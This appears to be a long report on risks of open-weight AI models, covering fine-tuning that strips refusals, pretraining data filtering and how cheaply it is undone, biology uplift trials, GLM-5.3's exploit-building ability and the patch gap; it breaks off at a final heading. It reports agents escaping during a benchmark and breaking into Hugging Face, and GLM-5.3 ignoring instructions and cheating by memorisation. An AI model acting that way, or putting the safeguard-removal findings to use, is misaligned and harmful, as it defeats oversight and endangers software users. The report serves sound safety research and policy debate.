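For biology, they gave the model a web browser and used reinforcement learning on specialist questions, including exercises in finding mistakes in lab procedures. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, practical know-how that papers tend to omit, but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was still worse than human experts at debugging procedures. In further tests with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than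 a version of DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing.

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss for hacking on 264 puzzles from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. This barely helped. The model had never refused such puzzles, so there were no refusals to remove, and it mostly failed for general reasons such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. On five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them.

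OpenAI's threshold for concern is a level it calls "High", which a model reaches in biology by giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, and the altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3 overall. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier, and OpenAI released the model.

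The comparison with other open models was uneven because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own, gpt-oss. Fine-tuning the others would probably have raised their scores too, which would make gpt-oss's contribution look smaller. A more serious concern is that the team may not have gotten the most out of gpt-oss. The team used small training sets and basic tools, and did not try training the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although anyone with enough money can now repeat the experiment on the public weights.

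This result was reassuring because gpt-oss was weaker than o3, but open models have since overtaken o3. For example, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released ten months after gpt-oss, to be as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that developers would then need new ways to stop people from training models for harmful tasks.

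### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the knowledge it was trained to withhold. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that had never learned the material would be harder to make harmful. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. In place of real weapons information, they used biology that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless.

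They designed a filter with two steps:

1. A program searches each document for terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those that it judges to be about the unwanted subject.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had flagged. These documents made up 8.4% of the main training set, and many were harmless. The two-step filter used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

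The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the stand-in biology, they scored close to chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues used this format because the standard multiple-choice test was easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

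They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles did not restore the filtered knowledge, though it quickly broke the added safeguards. Businesses that adapt a filtered model are therefore less likely to weaken its safeguards by accident.

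But the attack was small compared with the original training:

550 billion / 305 million ≈ 1,800

An attacker could therefore run it with less than a thousandth of the developer's computing power. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker who already had suitable data could reverse the filtering for less than $100 in computing.

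O'Brien and colleagues think getting the data may be the harder part. The stand-in data and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous data might be harder to assemble. They add that nobody yet understands how the effort spent on such data relates to the damage it could do. Filtering may therefore stop people with computing power but little expertise, and do much less against a well-funded team of biologists.

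### When the user supplies the facts

A model trained on filtered data can still use facts it didn't learn in training if they are in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. An attacker might get a similar effect by connecting a filtered model to a search engine.

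A technique called circuit breaking helped here. It alters a trained model so that its internal processing breaks down on a chosen subject, even when the prompt contains the answer. But when O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with the supplied abstracts, every defence they tested failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

A person who can find the right paper could also read it without a model, so the model may add little. That argument is weaker if the model can find papers a novice wouldn't know to look for, or can explain them. Experts search better than novices, and Casper and colleagues suspect that models that know a subject also search it better. If so, filtering would still hinder a model with web access, but they know of no direct test on large models.

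O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology. They had Claude rewrite scientific documents to contain errors, and mixed them into the last part of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on the stand-in tests. The documents may have taught the models enough vocabulary to guess better.

The effect of filtering also depends on how the developer does it. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology-related sources. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in the same way, and found no clear difference in how well they did on biology. OpenAI did not say how much it removed, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter missed too much or the model learned the subject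 from what was left.

Filtering works best against dangers that depend on precise knowledge found in few documents. Filtering out insults or violent language has not reliably made models harder to misuse, perhaps because being abusive takes no special knowledge. Filtering out hacking knowledge would also make a model worse at securing software, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

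### Stronger filters, and what they cost to undo

Researchers improved on this in 2026, mostly using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. If a history of a war contains two sentences on treating wounds, their method can remove those and keep the rest. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, ended up with about as much medical ability as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to reducing computing power by a factor of only about 30. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, despite a worry that a model might need to understand a subject to recognise a bad request.

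Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them against the model: after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made it worse at predicting medical text. To test the result, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for models with about a billion weights:

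| Safeguard | Tokens needed to undo it | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filtering words and phrases | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Filtering, with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20 |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, from a factor of three in the smallest model to 20 in the largest. But the largest model was trained on about 20 billion tokens, and undoing even the best safeguard took only about a ten-thousandth as much text. The leading open models are hundreds of times bigger, and it is uncertain whether the trend continues at that size.

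Rathi and Radford's method looks much weaker in this table than their factor of 7,000 suggests. Their figure measures how little medicine the model learned in training, while the table measures how quickly it learns medicine afterwards. That speed is what matters for an open release, and a model with good general abilities can learn a missing subject quickly.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested filtering in protein language models, which learn patterns in proteins much as chatbots learn patterns in text. Biologists use these models to design medicines, and developers usually publish their weights. Removing virus proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and left the rest of their abilities mostly intact. In the largest model, with 3 billion weights, fine-tuning on the removed data restored the lost performance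 for $47 to $79 in computing. By the six-operations rule, that took less than half of one percent of the original training:

6 × 3 billion × 315 billion ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations to train

2.4 × 10¹⁹ / 5.7 × 10²¹ ≈ 0.4%

The cost rose with the size of the model, but it is still tiny for anyone who has the data.

### Biology, from test scores to the laboratory

Current open models know a lot of biology. The Next Web reports that the safety non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and hacking tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not grade the answers for accuracy. It also left the model's trained refusals in place, so its results are a lower bound on what someone could get from the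 weights.

Two trials in 2026 tested whether such knowledge helps people, with mixed results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The 57 participants worked at computers, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. On three of the four tests for which experts' scores were available, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the participants weren't making full use of them.

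In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to do eight weeks of lab work with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The tasks represented the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

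The AI group did better on some of the work. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group generally got further through each procedure. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

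Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit. It does show that a fourfold improvement on written tasks need not mean an equal improvement in the laboratory, where people also need steady hands, the right materials and practice. Both trials used models from 2025, and the best open models are now more capable, so the results don't set an upper limit on what a current open model could contribute, especially to someone who already has laboratory skills.

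In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. The case against open release depends partly on providers of closed models stopping most misuse, and this evidence suggests that they did not in 2025.

Since no safeguard in the weights is reliable, some protection has to come from elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends several layers, including controls on making and buying DNA. These controls work regardless of which model an attacker used, so they still work after a release.

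### What developers do in practice

Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular language models released in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, gpt-oss and GLM-4.5. Six reports mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI reported trying to break its own safeguards by altering the model. None of the reports mentioned training designed to resist tampering, giving access in stages, or ways of tracing copies after release. A developer may take precautions without describing them, so these counts cover only what developers disclosed. They also predate Z.ai's delayed release of GLM-5.3.

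In SaferAI's 2026 comparison, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test on it. CAISI's results help explain GLM-5.2's lack of refusals. In CAISI's tests, the model turned down most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to build exploits when this was presented as a technical task. It seems to react more to how a request sounds than to what the work could be used for.

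Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, although it later co-wrote one with Concordia AI. These frameworks usually state which test results would lead a developer to restrict a model. Most leading closed developers have one, but Zhang notes that nobody knows whether companies would keep these commitments under pressure. Safeguards on closed models vary too. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the developers can at least fix these weaknesses.

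### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, the most basic being that no known safeguard survives enough fine-tuning on enough data. Researchers can only hope to make tampering too expensive or difficult for most attackers. Inventors of new defences often report that their methods withstand thousands of training examples, but when other teams attack them, the best defences added after training last only a few hundred steps. This is a reason to be cautious about newer ideas, such as the method described in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* for locking a genetic model's weights against retraining.

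There is also no standard way to test how well a model resists tampering. A defence may withstand one kind of fine-tuning but fail when the attacker changes the settings, and testing every combination would cost too much. Attackers can also merge models, compress them or remove parts of the network, and researchers have studied these attacks much less. Hosting sites may receive thousands of altered models a day and cannot test them all.

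Developers could retain more control by releasing only some of a model's layers and keeping the rest on their own servers. But this slows the model down, and nobody knows how easily users could reconstruct the missing layers. Hidden marks in the weights could help investigators trace a model, though current ones often fail after ordinary fine-tuning or compression. Neither technique would let a developer release a model openly and keep the control it has over a closed one.

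Casper and colleagues add that companies have little commercial reason to work on this. Tamper-resistant safeguards cost money, may make the model slightly worse, and mainly protect people who aren't customers.

### What a published recipe changes

When a developer releases only the weights, outsiders can test whether a model seems to lack knowledge of a subject, but they can't tell whether that knowledge is absent or only suppressed. The difference matters because suppressed knowledge comes back much faster. If the developer also releases the training data and filtering code, they can search for dangerous documents that the filter missed and measure how much useful science it removed.

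O'Brien and colleagues published their models, training data and filtering code, but withheld the documents they had removed. Others can check what the models were trained on without receiving a ready-made collection of the material the filter was meant to exclude. A developer might one day prove that it left out certain data without publishing any of its training data, by attaching a cryptographic proof to the training run. Producing such proofs for models with billions of weights currently takes far too much computation.

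A recipe also shows other people how to train the same model without the filter, but for now this probably adds little risk. For an attacker who has the dangerous data, fine-tuning the finished model would be far cheaper than repeating the pretraining, and it needs only the weights.

That could change if safeguards improve. If suppression during training made a finished model very expensive to corrupt, a well-funded attacker would have more reason to retrain without the safeguard, and a complete recipe would be more useful to them. Suppression also uses the dangerous documents as training material, so a developer that published all its training data would have to publish them too. It could withhold them, but then nobody else could reproduce the safeguard exactly or check what it covers.

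## What GLM-5.3 shows about open models and cyberattacks

If users can strip the safeguards from a released model, the harm depends on what the model can do and who uses it. For years, critics of open release relied mostly on forecasts of that harm. GLM-5.3 is the first real test of their argument. Z.ai published its weights in late summer 2026, and it builds working attacks on modern software about as well as a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public in April. If the critics are right about cyberattacks, the damage should eventually become visible.

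### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general sale. The company called it the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits on its own from start to finish. An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw, for example to steal files or take over a computer. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access under the name Project Glasswing. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) still expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase within months.

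The length of the defenders' head start depended on the developers of open models. By late June, Uren thought restricting Mythos no longer made much difference (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, 2026). The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just called on organisations to prepare. Uren took this to mean the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep abilities like Mythos's from malicious users.

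In July, Britain's AISI published the measurements behind its estimate that open models' lag behind closed ones in cyber ability had shrunk to between four and seven months. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that need a security expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where an attacker who is already inside must complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that this would take an expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

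AISI gave the network result less weight because it had fewer tests of that kind. The network also had no defenders or alarms. AISI cautioned that the estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would soon match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not match it. The British and American agencies tested the model together before its weights came out, and published the results on 23 July in UK AISI / CAISI (2026). They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a flaw and tries to build an exploit for it. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any instructions on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the strongest closed models, with their providers' safeguards switched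 off, achieved it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, so it could already take over a small, badly defended network if someone gave it a way in. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites these results as a sign that open models may be less of a threat than the alarm about them suggests.

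Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three weeks later, on 14 August. It said it was holding back the weights for two weeks because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws, and that it would use the time to test and strengthen its controls. During the delay, only selected security partners had access. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict their strongest hacking models to registered organisations, but they can keep doing so for as long as they like.

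Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 describes the cyber ability as "emergent", although Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws. The card gives these scores:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards an exploit | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 70 | 130 | 293 |

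Before GLM-5.3, open models could already find flaws almost as well as closed ones. GLM-5.3 improved far more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Defenders can often repair a flaw without building an exploit, although a working exploit helps them decide which repairs are urgent. The step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 therefore probably helped attackers more than defenders. Z.ai's figures look sound, since the joint British and American assessment put GLM-5.2 at 24% and Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench.

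### What outside testers found

In an assessment published on 17 September, the American agency CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date and estimated that it was about four months behind leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Anthropic's report followed on 29 September and compared GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview. As Fasano and colleagues counted them, GLM-5.3 built a working browser exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, or 12% and 14%. The difference of 1.5 percentage points is smaller than the uncertainty from chance alone. Treating the attempts as independent, the standard error of the difference is:

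√(2 × 0.13 × 0.87 / 410) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

The two models are indistinguishable on this test. Within about five months of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, a model equally skilled at building browser exploits was free to download.

Fasano and colleagues also tried simple ways to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards. These worked between 64% and 100% of the time, but never against Claude models with their usual safeguards. The difference matters most when people use GLM-5.3 through a hosting company, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

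On 16 October, Epoch AI estimated the cyber gap at six to seven months, longer than CAISI's estimate of four months. The two use different tests, and both convert a difference in scores into a length of time. When the closed frontier advances in jumps, a difference of a few points can add months to the estimate. If GLM-5.3 scores slightly below a closed model from April, the most recent closed model it does match may be much older.

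Japan's AI Safety Institute found that a test can easily miss a model's ability. On 2 October, after testing GLM-5.2, it reported that the ability to build advanced exploits had spread to open models only to a limited extent. It then ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench under the same conditions, and the model scored 0.61 out of 16 points, well below GLM-5.2. The logs showed that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing to the scoring program on 32 of the 41 tasks.

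The institute changed three settings that controlled whether the model used its reasoning mode and kept its earlier reasoning. Under the new settings, GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37. Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model included for comparison, scored 5.22. GLM-5.3 reached the most serious level on eight tasks, Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none. The whole run of 41 tasks cost about $679, or $17 a task, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

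The institute published these results on 30 October, so its reassuring conclusion had lasted four weeks. CAISI measured about 9.8 points on the same benchmark, but it counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed only one. Attackers can also try as often as they like and change the settings when an attempt fails.

ExploitBench doesn't measure the ability to take over a computer through a web page. It runs V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, by itself, without the sandbox that Chrome uses to contain damage. The V8 flaws it tests are also public, and GLM-5.3 may have seen explanations of them in training.

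The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks and examined how much the model relied on memory. It used thirteen scenarios modelled on real incidents, in which the attacker has to find a route through a simulated network and recover from mistakes. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test.

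In a separate experiment, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had often memorised the original code, which can make a planted change easier to spot. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed. In further tests, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to.

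Some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill may therefore not carry over to private software it has never seen. That limit would do little to protect open-source programs, whose code the model may have memorised. The model is also a risky tool for defenders, since an agent that ignores one instruction may ignore a rule about which computers it may access.

### Attacking before the fix arrives

The most realistic test of GLM-5.3 exploited a delay in software updates called the patch gap. Developers of open-source programs often publish the code that fixes a flaw before users receive the update. In the meantime, an attacker can study the fix, work out what was wrong and attack people who still have the old version. Doing this used to take an expert a lot of time.

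In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this alone. They gave the model only the information that was public when each version of the Firefox browser came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Anyone who visited the resulting web page would have given the attacker access to files on their computer, without clicking on anything. The researchers ran the attacks in an offline environment.

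Each successful attack used about $1,000 of computing. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including the preliminary tests and the work of building a realistic environment. Divided among the six versions, that comes to at least:

$100,000 / 6 ≈ $17,000 per version

A criminal group could afford an attack even if it started from nothing and had to pay some of the preparation costs. Once it had a working setup, the next attack would cost closer to $1,000.

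The six successes were not fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same additional, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. Ament and colleagues reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Later attacks of this kind should therefore be harder, at least until someone finds another way past those protections.

They also spent about $100,000 trying similar attacks on Chrome, and none succeeded. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open model might get further. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out five days after their article, looked stronger at this work in Moonshot's early figures.

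Anthropic may have had more success against Chrome. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), a French news summary written by AI agents, reports that the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash built a reliable attack on the browser for $20.40. Both results could be right if Anthropic tested an older version or a more easily exploited flaw. The summary alone is weak evidence, and the price is hard to interpret without knowing how much help the model had.

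Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 through Z.ai and other companies, none of which blocked the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, but they say it was otherwise indistinguishable from a real attack. They make no claim about whether open models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

They advise shortening the patch gap. Developers can keep a security fix private until they are ready to release it, and can move fixes from test versions to ordinary users faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but an attacker who needs 12 hours can still use most of that week. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out what a Windows update fixed without seeing the source code, so keeping code private offers less protection than it once did.

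### What open models have done for defenders

The best-known defensive use of an open model is Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. The agents had escaped while OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, the exploit-building test in the table above. Axios reported that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help.

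This directly supports one argument for open release. During a break-in, a company may not have time to persuade a provider to allow its requests, and it doesn't need anyone's permission to use a model it can run itself.

However, Hugging Face needed only GLM-5.2, whose exploit scores were less than half of GLM-5.3's, so the case gives little support for releasing a model that is better at attacks. A closed provider could also solve much of the problem by registering trusted defenders in advance and relaxing its safeguards for them. That would help large companies more than volunteers who maintain small programs and have never thought of applying.

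Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers. Project Glasswing's defenders found more than 10,000 flaws with Mythos Preview. Both arrangements clearly produce useful discoveries, but the counts don't show which is better, because the flaws differ in importance and Glasswing had a head start.

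Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. It counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers:

217 / (217 + 4,866) ≈ 4%

Some repairs may be missing from the ledger, and defenders may have dealt with the worst flaws first. But if the figure is even roughly right, human maintainers are now the bottleneck, and giving more people a model that finds flaws will lengthen the queue of unrepaired flaws, though a model that also writes and tests good repairs could shorten it. Every published repair also gives attackers a hint about how to attack computers that have not installed it.

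### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

In early October, Nathan Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview so alarming, yet there was little public sign of change more than a month after its weights were released. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought they would look like existing trends speeding up rather than a sudden change in risk. He added that critics' prediction of unprecedented harm from current open models was testable and seemed likely to be wrong.

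Within weeks, a wave of serious software flaws and hacks led people online to speak of "Black October". On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his claim but said he was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing, and thought that only the first had happened so far.

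When some critics told Lambert that nobody serious had predicted a true disaster, he cited examples from April. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic wrote that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe". Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger, expected "chaos" from a flood of exploits for previously unknown flaws. Lambert considers this warning more reasonable than the others.

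Some of these statements are easier to test than others. Wiblin's condition came close to being met when GLM-5.3's weights appeared, so a long period without a disaster would count against him. Anthropic wrote only that the consequences could be severe, which an autumn without a disaster can't refute. Lambert replies that what matters is how the public and the government understood the warnings. That is a fair complaint about the debate, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's cautious warning was a failed prediction.

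Lambert's reasoning also has a gap. Even if GLM-5.3 is as dangerous as Mythos Preview, it arrived almost five months later, after defenders had used Mythos to search critical software for flaws and companies had received repeated warnings. A calm September therefore doesn't show that April would have been calm. But if maintainers fixed only a small share of the flaws Glasswing found, the head start may have helped less than Anthropic hoped, and September would be a better guide to April.

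Joshua Saxe made a different criticism before Lambert's claim, arguing in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that everyone is watching for the wrong kind of harm. Saxe points out that cybercrime is an economy with many specialised jobs, from selling access to hacked networks to moving the money, and that most of it isn't limited by any single task, such as building exploits. A private model as good as GLM-5.2 could help with many of these tasks at once, for example by letting one person manage a team of hacking agents that break into networks and spread through them.

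If Saxe is right, the damage would come from a growing number of ordinary break-ins rather than a single catastrophe. That is close to what Lambert calls an acceleration. He and Lambert disagree less about what is likely to happen than about how bad it would be, and the hospitals and small companies that were attacked might not agree that the outcome was fine.

### Can anyone trace the autumn's attacks to open models?

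PHP2Shell and the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance did the most to revive the argument in October, but neither is good evidence against open weights.

PHP2Shell is a pair of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and several large organisations, including the BBC, temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget recounts in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

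People trying to make software safer made this discovery with help from AI. Attackers could later have used an open model to turn the fixes into exploits, as Epoch's researchers did with Firefox. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but it had no reports of mass exploitation.

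In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that only the hijacking was new and that the other steps needed no AI. North Korean hackers had also been stealing cryptocurrency for years before any capable open model existed. The theft shows the danger of connecting an AI tool to valuable systems, and gives no particular reason to blame downloadable weights.

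Some attacks have closer links to open models, but they are less dramatic. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reports. That was before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and an open-source agent may run on a closed model, since an agent is a program wrapped around a model. Japan's AI Safety Institute mentions a reported case in which attackers installed an open-weight model on hijacked cloud computers, according to 日本時事新聞. This shows that attackers use such models, but not that the model let them do something they otherwise couldn't.

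The public record will probably undercount the misuse of open models. Saxe cites two cases in which Anthropic documented hackers using AI, including what it called the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. Anthropic could report on them because it can see how customers use its models. No outsider can see how a model is used on an attacker's own machines, and investigators can't normally tell from an exploit which model wrote it.

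A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose attackers had carried out five serious attacks with GLM-5.3, and investigators could identify the model in one case out of ten. The chance that they would have identified it in none of the five is:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Under these invented numbers, the chance of no known case would be over 50%. With fifty attacks, it would fall to about 0.5%. The lack of known cases since GLM-5.3's release is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large number of serious attacks with the model, but poor evidence against a few.

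Many people could certainly attempt a cyberattack with GLM-5.3. Hugging Face has shown about 410,000 downloads of the model in a month, though many are repeat downloads by companies and automated systems. According to Le Fil IA, modified versions that don't refuse requests were circulating by the end of September.

Statistics on software flaws are suggestive but don't separate open models from closed ones. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports more than 100,000 by mid-November, and says that VulnCheck credits most of the surge to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. A steady share of a doubled total still means about twice as many exploited flaws:

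100,000 × 0.014 = 1,400, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025

That fits an acceleration. It doesn't identify the cause, because closed models improved over the same months and more researchers were looking for flaws.

### What a few months give defenders

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models know roughly what anyone will be able to do a few months later, and can look for the same flaws first. Whether the time is enough depends on how quickly they can finish the job:

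time to spare = gap − (time to find the flaw + time to write the fix + time for users to install it)

About 20 weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. A gap that long can be ample for fixing one product and almost useless for another, as an example with invented repair times shows. If a browser company needs four weeks to find a flaw, one to fix it and one to update its users, it finishes with 14 weeks to spare. If the maker of a hospital scanner also needs four weeks to find a flaw, but then 12 to test a fix and a year to get every hospital to install it, the last hospital gets the fix 48 weeks too late.

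Z.ai's two-week delay worked the same way on a smaller scale. It was long enough for partners to find and fix some flaws in software that updates itself every week, but far too short for factories, hospitals or power companies to patch their systems. Its main benefit was probably giving Z.ai time to test the model and adjust the safeguards on its own service.

Also, only people with access to the better model get time to prepare. Glasswing's partners could use Mythos Preview from April, but most small software projects could not. They could first run a comparable model on their own machines on the same day that attackers could. Supporters of open release can reasonably say that restricted access protects the well connected first. Critics can reply that billions of people use large companies' software, so repairing it first protects more people.

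As long as open models lag behind closed ones, defenders get a head start on each new generation of open models. GPT-6 Astra's much better results on Irregular's scenarios suggest that closed models are well ahead of GLM-5.3, so defenders who can use them can now prepare for the open models of 2027. This advantage disappears if open models catch up completely, or if flaws are found so much faster than they are fixed that every head start ends with the same backlog. In the second case, faster repairs help more than a longer gap. AISI's post repeats the British cybersecurity agency's advice to invest in basic protections and AI-assisted defence, neither of which depends on which model an attacker uses.

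### What would count as evidence by mid-2027

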